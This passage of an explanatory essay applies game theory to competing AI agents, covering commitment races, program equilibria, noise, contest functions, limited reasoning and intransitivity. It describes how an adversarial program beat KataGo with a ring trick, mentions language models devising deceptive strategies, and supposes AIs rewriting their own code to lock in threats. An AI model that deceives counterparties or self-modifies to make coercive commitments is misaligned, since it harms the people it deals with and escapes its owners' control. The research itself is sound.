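In Chicken, A needs to make B believe that A won't swerve. The traditional method is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. B then has to swerve, and A doesn't need to predict anything. Prediction lets an agent choose well given what its opponent will do, while commitment lets it change what the opponent will do. An agent might have a great deal of one power and none of the other. The omniscient driver, for example, can predict but can't commit, unlike the extorter who goes to lunch.

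If committing first is valuable, agents may race to do it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the danger for what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. The agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms to one that learns of the commitment before making its own.

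The race becomes disastrous when two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet, their commitments lock them into a war.

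Even a simple bargain can produce such a disagreement. Say A and B have 100 units of computing time to divide, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the time in proportion to the most each could use, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A has committed to getting 67 and B to getting 50, they can't both be satisfied. Each regards the other as the bully, although both demands follow from textbook principles.

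Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming have a reason to commit early instead of thinking longer. He compares their situation to the centipede game because both agents would benefit if both waited and learned more, but each is tempted to move before the other. In response to the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people, he says that AI systems could commit themselves more firmly by altering their own code, and that some might be harder to retaliate against. Still, he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

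The danger of a crash also discourages racing to commit. In Chicken with the 100-point crash, suppose A must decide whether to throw out its wheel without seeing whether B has done the same. If B has, A gets −100 by committing and 2 by keeping its wheel and swerving. If B hasn't and will respond sensibly, A gets 4 by committing, or 3 by keeping its wheel if both then swerve. Committing is the better choice only if the chance that B has already committed is below 1 in 103. Agents that estimate this chance correctly would rarely commit blindly, so a disaster is more likely between agents that badly underestimate it or misjudge what the other will consider reasonable. An agent also can't commit if its owner can rewrite it at will, unless the owner is bound too.

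### Agents that read each other's code

Programs can combine prediction and commitment in a way that people can't. Suppose each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submits a program, each program can read the other's code, and a computer then runs both. Submitting the program commits the player, and reading the code allows a prediction. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considered this program:

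*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise defect.*

If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its own program, so this is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the underlying game. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

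The two programs' source code must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy is enough to make the programs defect. Two developers working separately would almost never write identical code, so researchers looked for programs whose choices depend on what the opponent's code does rather than how it is written.

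One solution is to use mathematical proof, as the programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains a later version, which searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements.

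Two copies that meet will cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. This seems circular, but it follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of S, both programs would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate.

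Another approach is for a program to predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code, but this never finishes if the opponent does the same. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a version that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. If ε is 5% and two of these programs play each other, the simulation goes through 20 levels on average before one cooperates immediately, and every level above then cooperates too. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 points in 5% of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating.

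With three players, each simulation has to run two others, so the number of simulations can grow very quickly. At least the proof-based programs can cooperate with one another even when their designs differ, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

Most real agents know much less than this about each other. Duclaux and colleagues note that one agent may be able to question another without seeing its internal workings, or may know only that both come from the same company. They model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable in equilibrium.

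An LLM agent could also write a short program to make its decisions, so that nobody has to prove things about a huge neural network. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models submit such programs and found cooperative strategies, but also deceptive ones.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved that his programs can sustain equal cooperation and any other division that some combination of moves produces, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it to. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* gives a still more general result for a model in which computing time reduces players' payoffs.

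These are one-shot versions of the folk theorem for repeated games. By that theorem, if players are patient enough, almost every such division results from some Nash equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. A can average anything up to 13/3 while B still gets at least 1. An extorter's average approaches the same limit as it gets greedier.

In one unfair arrangement, the players alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which B cooperates and A defects. A averages 4 points a round and B averages 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect for ever. B is most tempted to cheat in a round where both should cooperate, because it could take 5 points at once and then 1 in every later round. But if the probability of another round is above about 0.84, B does better by keeping to the arrangement, and A has no reason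 to depart from it either.

The reverse arrangement, in which A averages 1.5 and B averages 4, is also an equilibrium. So are equal cooperation at 3 each and permanent defection at 1 each. Both players could be perfectly rational in all four, so rationality alone doesn't determine who gets the larger share. That depends on what each expects the other to accept, which could come from custom, an earlier agreement or a commitment that one of them made first. A better reasoner might find more of these equilibria than its opponent, including many in which it gets only 1.5.

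## What noise does to games and contests

Tit for tat and the extortion strategies rely on players making the moves they intend and seeing each other's moves correctly. Real agents sometimes fail at both. A software agent may misread a message or send an order twice, and its partner can't easily tell a slip from a deliberate defection. Chance also affects the outcome of most contests, and it can produce a dominant agent even when no agent is better than the others.

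### Tit for tat after a mistake

Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move with a small probability ε in every round. They cooperate until one, say A, defects by mistake. In the next round B copies that defection while A copies B's cooperation, and in the round after that they swap back. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) notes that the pair can get locked into this alternation. Only another mistake ends it, and that mistake is as likely to leave them both defecting as both cooperating.

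We can find the long-run average by treating the match as moving between three phases: mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection. A pair that is cooperating or defecting starts to alternate with probability 2ε per round, since either player can slip. An alternating pair moves to mutual cooperation with probability ε and to mutual defection with probability ε. (Two mistakes in one round are rare enough to ignore.) In the long run, moves into and out of each phase must balance, so alternation takes up twice as much time as either of the other phases. The pair therefore spends half its rounds alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. An alternating player gets 5 and 0 in turn, so each of the four possible payoffs occurs in a quarter of the rounds, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, compared with 3 without errors.

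This result does not depend on the error rate ε. Rarer mistakes only delay the damage. If ε is 1%, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average before the first mistake, and 82% of ten-round matches contain no mistakes. Noise would therefore hardly matter in a short tournament, but it would matter a lot for two agents that trade with each other thousands of times a day.

### Generosity and win-stay, lose-shift

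The simplest repair is to stop retaliating. At a 1% error rate, a player that always cooperates averages 2.96 against tit for tat. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) finds that always cooperating is the best reply to tit for tat when mistakes are rare, among strategies that pick a definite move from the last round's result. But the best reply to a player that always cooperates is to always defect. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, can also be exploited by an opponent that defects every other round, which goes unpunished and averages 4.

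Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it cooperates with probability g. Because it forgives at random, an opponent can't predict which defections it will forgive. Suppose A plays this strategy and B considers defecting once and then cooperating again. B gains 2 points by defecting (5 instead of 3). In the next round A retaliates with probability 1 − g, and if it does, B loses 3 points (0 instead of 3). B gains nothing overall if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so A can forgive at most one defection in three (g ≤ 1/3) without inviting exploitation.

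Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5, and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Suppose A and B both use this strategy, and A defects by mistake while B cooperates. A earns 5 and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so they switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

| Strategy | Average against itself, 1% errors | What a permanent defector averages against it, no errors |
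|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit for tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 5.00 |

Both repairs recover nearly all the points that tit for tat loses to mistakes, but they give more points to a defector. At these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is only just vulnerable to defectors. With 1% errors, a permanent defector averages 2.99 against it, slightly more than win-stay, lose-shift players average against each other. It would resist defectors if mutual cooperation were worth a little more than 3. Its advantage is that it exploits players that always cooperate. If it defects against one by accident, it gets 5 and keeps defecting. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) reports that win-stay, lose-shift outcompetes generous tit for tat in models of the evolution of cooperation.

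### Tournaments with errors

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament among 176 strategies in which each move had a 5% chance of being flipped. They repeated it 50,000 times to average out luck. They had trained some of the strategies, which were lookup tables, small neural networks and similar programs, to maximise their total score against a large collection of opponents.

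The highest median score went to a hand-designed program called Desired Belief Strategy (DBS), which analyses its opponent's behaviour and allows for noise. Two strategies trained with noise came next, followed by three trained without it. In the same team's error-free tournament, DBS came twelfth, behind eleven trained strategies. So a 5% error rate changed the winner, although strategies trained without errors still did well.

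Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, varied the conditions much more. They drew random groups from 195 strategies and ran more than 45,000 tournaments, about half of them with noise. The noise level could be anything from 0 to 100%. At 50% every player moves at random, and at 100% every player does the opposite of what it intends. Noise made first place much less secure. The best strategy's median finish was about 6% of the way down the ranking in tournaments with noise below 50%, compared with less than 1% in tournaments without noise and with a fixed number of rounds.

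DBS, which was designed for noise, wasn't among the top 15 in these noisy tournaments, but a strategy that never forgives a defection and one that always defects both were. The closer the error rate gets to 50%, the less an opponent's move reveals about its intentions, and the less point there is in rewarding or punishing it. A strategy that is best at an error rate of 5% may be a poor choice at 30%, so an agent needs to know how noisy its surroundings are before it can decide how forgiving to be.

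### Extortion with misread moves

Errors also weaken zero-determinant strategies, which let a player force an unfair split on its opponent when both see every move correctly. An extorter never cooperates if both players defected in the previous round, but sometimes does if only its opponent cooperated. The extorter defected in both cases, so it can tell them apart only by its opponent's move.

Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when players sometimes misread that move. Player A then occasionally takes B's defection for cooperation and rewards it. They proved that even a tiny error rate prevents A from both imposing the split and making sure that it never earns less than B. (A could still make sure of the second by always defecting, but then it would extort nothing.)

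A weaker kind of extortion survives. A has to measure both players' gains from a baseline higher than the 1 point for mutual defection. With an extortion factor of 3, A still gains three times as much as B above that baseline but also loses three times as much below it, so B can finish ahead.

Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose derived exact limits in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021). The table applies their formulas to average payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The error rate is the probability that a player misreads the other's move, and A uses the lowest baseline that the errors allow.

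| Error rate | Smallest factor A can impose | Factor 3, B always cooperates | Factor 3, B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | A 3.73, B 1.91 | A 1.00, B 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.3 | A 3.66, B 2.02 | A 0.97, B 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.8 | A 3.57, B 2.15 | A 0.93, B 1.27 |
| 20% | 4.3 | impossible | impossible |

At an error rate of 10%, B still does best by cooperating, so A still gets the larger share if B simply adjusts its play to score more. But if B refuses to cooperate, it now wins the match, while without errors it could only draw. Above an error rate of about 29%, A has no strategy of this kind. Errors also narrow the range within which A can fix B's payoff, from 1 to 3 without errors to about 1.13 to 2.75 at 10%.

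Uncertainty about how long the game will last makes extortion harder still. If each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, the smallest factor at a 10% error rate rises from 1.8 to 2.4. A cleverer rule that also depends only on the last round wouldn't help. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, searched all such strategies and found that the only others that can force a fixed linear relation between the payoffs ignore the opponent altogether.

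### Contest functions

In a contest for a single prize, the stronger side can play without error and still lose. A contest function turns each side's strength into its probability of winning. The usual one, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, gives an agent of strength x facing a rival of strength y a chance of

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive strength is. If m is 0, the contest is a coin toss, and as m grows, the stronger side becomes almost certain to win. Each additional rival adds a term to the denominator.

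| m | 10% stronger than one rival | Twice as strong as one rival | Twice as strong as each of nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 18% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 31% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% | 64% |
| 20 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An agent with a small lead wins nearly every contest only if m is very large. Even at m = 4, an agent that is 10% better than its rival loses about two contests in five.

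Real contests become more decisive when they consist of many separate trials, because luck tends to average out. An agent that wins 67% of single games wins 86% of best-of-nine matches and 96% of best-of-25 matches. Contests also become more decisive when both sides share the same luck. If two agents hold the same shares, a market crash hurts both and doesn't change which is ahead. A contest that depends on one event, such as whether a particular server happens to have an unpatched flaw, is much less decisive. Luck therefore affects the three senses of winning differently. An agent can take over a market through thousands of small sales, which favours the better agent, but an attempt to disable a rival may depend on a single try.

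The value of m also depends on how strength is measured. Suppose an agent needs four times the computing power to double its ability. A contest with m = 4 when strength is measured by ability then has m = 2 when it is measured by computing power. A claim that AI contests are highly decisive therefore means little unless the measure of strength is specified.

Decisiveness also affects how hard rivals fight. Suppose two agents value a prize equally at V and can buy strength at a cost of 1 per unit. If m = 1, each agent gains by spending more until both spend V/4, so together they spend half the prize's value. If m = 2, each spends V/2, so together they spend all of it. A noisier contest gives the weaker side a better chance of winning and gives both sides less reason to spend heavily.

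### A winner made by luck

The yard-sale model, which Chakraborti proposed in 2002, shows that one agent can end up owning nearly everything without being better than the others. Each trade is between two agents drawn at random from a group. One gains, perhaps because the other overpaid, and a fair coin decides which. The amount at stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. No agent has any skill, and the total wealth never changes.

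Suppose two agents start with 100 coins each and bet 20% of the poorer one's wealth on each coin flip. After the first flip they have 120 and 80. The stake is now 16, so if the poorer agent wins the next flip it has 96, 4% less than it started with. With equal numbers of wins and losses, its wealth halves about every 34 flips for as long as it remains the poorer. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) explains that gains and losses shrink as an agent nears zero, which makes it hard to recover, while the richer agent can survive longer runs of losses. If instead the loser paid 20% of its own wealth, the poorer agent would lose 16 coins or win 24, and the two would drift back towards equality.

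*A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (Börgers and Greengard, 2023) gives a short proof that one agent's share of the wealth is certain to approach 100%. Each agent's chance of being the winner equals its starting share. Ten equally skilled trading agents with the same starting capital would therefore each have a 10% chance of ending up with almost all the capital. An observer who saw only the final balances might well conclude that the winner forecast prices better than the other nine.

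Börgers and Greengard show that an agent's attitude to risk has no effect on its chance of ending up with everything, so staking less doesn't protect a cautious agent. Smaller stakes do slow the process. If everyone stakes 2% instead of 20%, the poorer agent's wealth takes about 3,500 flips to halve instead of 34. Smaller stakes also reduce the edge the poorer agent needs to recover. At 20% stakes it must win more than 55% of the flips, but at 2% stakes 50.5% is enough. Limiting stakes therefore gives a slightly better agent time to recover from bad luck.

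Redistribution can set a fixed floor under each agent's wealth if every agent pays a small share of its wealth into a pool after each trade and the pool is divided equally. Börgers and Greengard point out that any such tax, however small, therefore prevents one agent from owning everything. But the floor can be very low. If ten agents each pay 0.1% per trade, each is guaranteed only 0.01% of the total wealth, so the tax alone doesn't rule out a leader with more than 99%.

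Wealth can also bring advantages, such as better data or cheaper credit. If the coin favours the richer agent, wealth still concentrates, and whether a tax can stop this depends on how strong the bias is. With a very large population, a tiny group holds a substantial share of all wealth if the tax is below a critical rate, and no such group persists above it. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) places the critical point where the redistribution and advantage parameters are equal.

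The model leaves out a lot, including that real trade usually creates wealth for both sides and that agents can refuse to deal or keep part of their savings out of reach. It also covers only the takeover of a market. In the model, the losing agents always keep some wealth, and the winner cannot disable them.

### Which equilibrium lasts

The folk theorem allows a repeated game a great many equilibria and gives no way to choose between them. Small errors can sometimes determine which ones prevail. In 1993 Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, studied populations whose members usually make the best reply to what others did recently but occasionally make a mistake. Such a population keeps moving between equilibria, but if mistakes are rare it spends nearly all its time in the ones that are hardest to leave by accident, which are called stochastically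 stable.

Suppose ten agents each choose whether to deal openly or to guard themselves, and each meets the other nine in every round. An open agent gets 4 when it meets another open agent and 0 when it meets a guarded one. A guarded agent gets 3 either way. All ten being open and all ten being guarded are both equilibria, although every agent gets more when all are open.

An agent does better by being open only if at least seven of the nine others are open. If all ten are open and three guard themselves by mistake in the same round, each of the other seven sees only six open partners and switches to being guarded. The three that made the mistake still see seven open partners and go back to being open, but by the following round they too are better off guarded. Moving from all guarded to all open takes eight simultaneous mistakes. If only seven agents opened up by mistake, each would see just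 six others open and would go back to guarding itself.

If each agent makes a mistake 1% of the time, three or more make one in the same round about once in 9,000 rounds, and eight or more about once in 200 trillion. The agents will spend almost all their time guarded, in the equilibrium that is worse for all of them. Making mistakes rarer would make the guarded equilibrium even more likely.

The result describes the very long run, which a population may never reach. With a hundred agents instead of ten, more than twenty would have to make an error in the same round to upset the open equilibrium, and at a 1% error rate that would practically never happen. A large population that began by dealing openly would keep doing so, and we could predict its behaviour better from its history than from stochastic stability.

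## Limited reasoning and strategies that beat each other in a circle

An agent that never makes a slip can still do badly if it stops reasoning too early, or if it reasons much further than its opponents and assumes that they have reasoned as far.

### Thinking one step further than the others

Suppose ten players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to guess higher. But if nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4. Repeating this argument forever leaves only 0, the game's Nash equilibrium.

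Level-k models assume that players give up after a few steps. A level-0 player guesses without thinking about the others, so level-0 guesses average about 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be level 1 and guesses 22.2. Here is a group that mixes these types with one player who reasons all the way to equilibrium:

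| Players | Reasoning | Guess | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Level 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | Level 1 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | Level 2 | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | All the way to equilibrium | 0 | 20 |

The average is 30 and the target is 20, so the level-2 players share the prize. The equilibrium player finishes behind seven of the other nine. This isn't an accident of the numbers. With five or more players, a lone guess of 0 always loses if everyone else guesses above 0, because the target is then closer to the lowest of the other guesses. (With two players the lower guess is always closer, so 0 can't lose.)

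The equilibrium becomes a better forecast if the same group keeps playing. If everyone guesses two-thirds of the previous round's average, the average falls from 30 to about 0.5 in ten rounds. A newcomer who guessed 0 at that point would still lose, but by a small margin.

Experimenters also use a game in which two players each request an amount of money from 11 to 20. Each player gets the amount they request, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other. Asking for 20 takes no thought, 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 is the best reply to 19, and so on. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave a language model prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mix of prompts that best reproduced people's choices in this game. They then had 4,500 people play 1,500 new games drawn at random from a set of 883,320.

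In the average game, the prompted language model gave the choices people made 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium did. It gave them 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k in which players expect a mixture of lower levels. So the formal model of limited reasoning apparently did no better than equilibrium here. The language model had learned a great deal about people from its training data, which probably explains part of its success.

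### Better actions are only more likely

Quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey proposed in 1995, describes players who usually choose well but not always. In its standard form, a player chooses action *a* with probability

P(*a*) = e^(λ·u(*a*)) / (sum of e^(λ·u(*b*)) over all actions *b*)

where u(*a*) is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how precisely the player chooses. If λ is 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The expected payoffs depend on how the opponent plays, and the opponent follows the same rule, so in equilibrium both players' probabilities have to fit together.

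In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, if the opponent cooperates with probability q, defecting pays 1 + q more than cooperating. Each player therefore cooperates with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(λ(1 + q))), which we can solve numerically:

| Precision λ | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.12 |
| No limit | 0% | 1.00 |

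Two imprecise players therefore each earn more than they would if both were perfect. But when a perfect player meets one with λ = 1, the perfect player averages 2.08 and the other 0.73.

These errors become rarer as the loss from them grows, whereas slips in carrying out a move happen at the same rate however large the loss. At λ = 1, a player picks an action that is 1 point worse than the alternative about 27% of the time, but one that is 10 points worse only about once in 22,000 choices. An agent that often makes small misjudgements may hardly ever make a disastrous one, so its overall error rate can be a poor guide to how often it would fail when the stakes are high.

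### Players who never settle

Players who can't work out an equilibrium might still reach it by learning. They do in the guessing game, but not in every game. Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and each shifts towards moves that would have done well so far. If one drifts towards rock, the other learns to play paper, so the first learns to play scissors. The only equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time, but the agents may circle around it for ever.

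According to *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied this case and found that the path of learning can be simple or complex depending on where the players start, and that it is chaotic in the zero-sum version. In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start grow until long-range forecasts become impossible. The players' average payoffs still reach the equilibrium value, as *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out, so the equilibrium correctly predicts their long-run payoffs but not their moves. In that paper's own model, the agents have largely the same interests, but they learn in steps of fixed size and keep failing to coordinate, so even their average payoffs fall short of equilibrium.

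*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) found that people also cycle. When they played repeatedly against randomly chosen partners, the group's mix of moves kept rotating, whereas equilibrium theory predicts random play with no pattern.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested how common such behaviour is by randomly generating two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. The players kept a running score for each move, based on what it would have earned against the opponent's recent play, and chose moves using the quantal response formula with these scores in place of payoffs. Learning usually settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot the past quickly. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, learning usually went into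 endless cycles or chaos. In the most chaotic cases, a move could go almost unused for a long time and then suddenly be played often.

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players rises. These results show that we can't assume adaptive agents will end up in equilibrium just because one exists. They don't show that most markets or negotiations are chaotic, because real games aren't random tables of payoffs, and many have a structure that makes them easier to learn.

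Chaos also limits how much a better predictor can gain. Galla and Farmer note that if play follows a cycle or a simple chaotic pattern, a careful observer could use data on past play to forecast the opponent's next moves. If the pattern has too many dimensions, no realistic amount of data would be enough. A superior forecaster might then have no advantage over a mediocre one, at least if both must learn from past play.

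### Whether capability is a single ranking

Calling one agent "more capable" than another suggests that we could rank all agents from weakest to strongest, with each usually beating those below it. A game is intransitive if this fails, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of strength ratings can predict all three results.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the problem mostly disappears among strong players. They pictured each game as a spinning top, with height representing general strength and width representing how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in circles. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways of losing to everyone. It is widest in the middle, where players have many styles that each beat some others, and narrows again towards the upper end, where skill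 matters more than style.

The middle can be extremely wide. A strategy can use its opening moves to encode its name, then win or deliberately lose depending on whether its opponent's name is on a list of those it should beat. With enough moves to spell out names, such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including enormous circles. Czarnecki and colleagues used this construction to prove that Go contains a circle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No sensible player would use them, but a learning program could waste a lot of time switching between strategies that beat one another, without becoming a stronger player.

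To measure the shape, the team took nine real games and created about 1,000 agents for each, mostly by running standard search programs at different depths and with different random seeds. They let the agents play one another and found the equilibrium mix of the whole group. The strategies in that mix formed the top layer. They removed this layer and repeated the process on the rest. In all nine games, the layers were largest at medium strength.

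Some games don't narrow to a tip as players get stronger. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so a strong player has to mix many of them, and the layers of strategies that beat each other in a circle kept growing towards the top. A company defending many servers against an intruder may have more in common with Blotto than with chess, although Czarnecki and colleagues treat Blotto as a theorist's game that people don't play for fun.

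### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by completely enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

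Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, facing weaker versions first. The team could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but couldn't see its internal values.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured it. KataGo apparently didn't recognise the danger. The new attacker won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search, 95.7% of games when KataGo searched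 with 4,096 visits, and 72% when it searched with 10 million.

The attacker is a bad Go player that loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur and most likely any professional. Human experts can also learn the ring trick and use it to beat superhuman programs.

Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that Go becomes transitive at high skill. The spinning-top study had sampled Go only on tiny boards, such as 3×3, and it generated its agents with ordinary search methods rather than by looking for one opponent's weaknesses. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that nothing beats an optimal player, so KataGo must have been further from the tip than its results suggested. But then we can't judge how close an agent is to the tip even from a long record of victories, and the hypothesis is little help in ranking real agents.

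Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the ring trick to the training data. The team itself ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other, and also built a new Go program with a different kind of network. Each defended program faced an attacker trained specifically against it:

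| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of known attacks in training (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers used variations of the ring trick that a human could handle about as easily as the original. Another attacker, trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, used an unrelated trick involving a gift of two stones. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

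The developer's examples did stop the original attacker completely, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. The attackers' main advantage was that they moved last, against an opponent that had stopped learning. They also needed to practise against the particular target. Without that practice, the original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the new kind of network, even at 512 visits. So an AI agent is probably easier to exploit if its rivals can run a copy of it thousands of times than if they meet it only in real dealings and it keeps changing.

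The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones. Some analysts had thought that people might need six (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin had studied KataGo for months, but he won the last game by quietly building territory. He also noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which puts it at a further disadvantage in games it starts from behind. Three games are too few to measure the gap between them, and Shin said before the match that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

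### Why a move that beats most others can be worth little

KataGo's weakness was a flaw that a perfect player wouldn't have. But even when both sides play perfectly, a much stronger option may bring only a small advantage. Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, gives one player an extra move, Dynamite, which beats rock and paper but loses to scissors. Dynamite is at least as good as paper against everything, so its holder stops using paper:

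| | Rival plays scissors | Rival plays rock | Rival plays paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holder plays scissors** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Holder plays rock** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Holder plays Dynamite** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In equilibrium the holder plays rock 4/9 of the time, Dynamite 3/9 and scissors 2/9. With this mix, its wins exceed its losses by an average of 1/9 per round, whatever the rival does. The rival guards against Dynamite by playing scissors more often, which the holder exploits mainly with rock, so Dynamite's value comes largely from how the rival must respond to it.

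Its value shrinks in a bigger game. Lohn considers one with seven moves on each side, in which each ordinary move beats one of the opponent's moves, loses to one and draws with the rest. Dynamite beats three, loses to one and draws with three. The holder's advantage is now only 1/35 per round, which comes from winning about 17% of rounds, losing 14% and drawing the others. It plays Dynamite just one time in ten. The rival's choices explain why:

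| Rival's moves | Share of play without Dynamite | Share of play with Dynamite |
|---|---|---|
| The one that beats Dynamite | 14% | 23% |
| The three that draw with it | 43% | 51% |
| The three that lose to it | 43% | 26% |

If the rival kept playing all seven moves equally often, the holder could play Dynamite every round and gain 2/7 per round. In equilibrium the rival adjusts, and the holder gains only a tenth of that.

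Suppose the rival then gets a weaker Dynamite that beats only two moves. In one of Lohn's examples, this cuts the holder's advantage from 1/35 to 1/45. In another, the weaker Dynamite beats a different pair of moves, and the rival comes out ahead by 1/56 per round. Only one of the holder's moves beats the weaker Dynamite, and the rival has an ordinary move that beats that one. In the second example, the weaker Dynamite also beats the only move that could stop that ordinary move. Which moves a new ability beats can therefore matter more than how many it beats.

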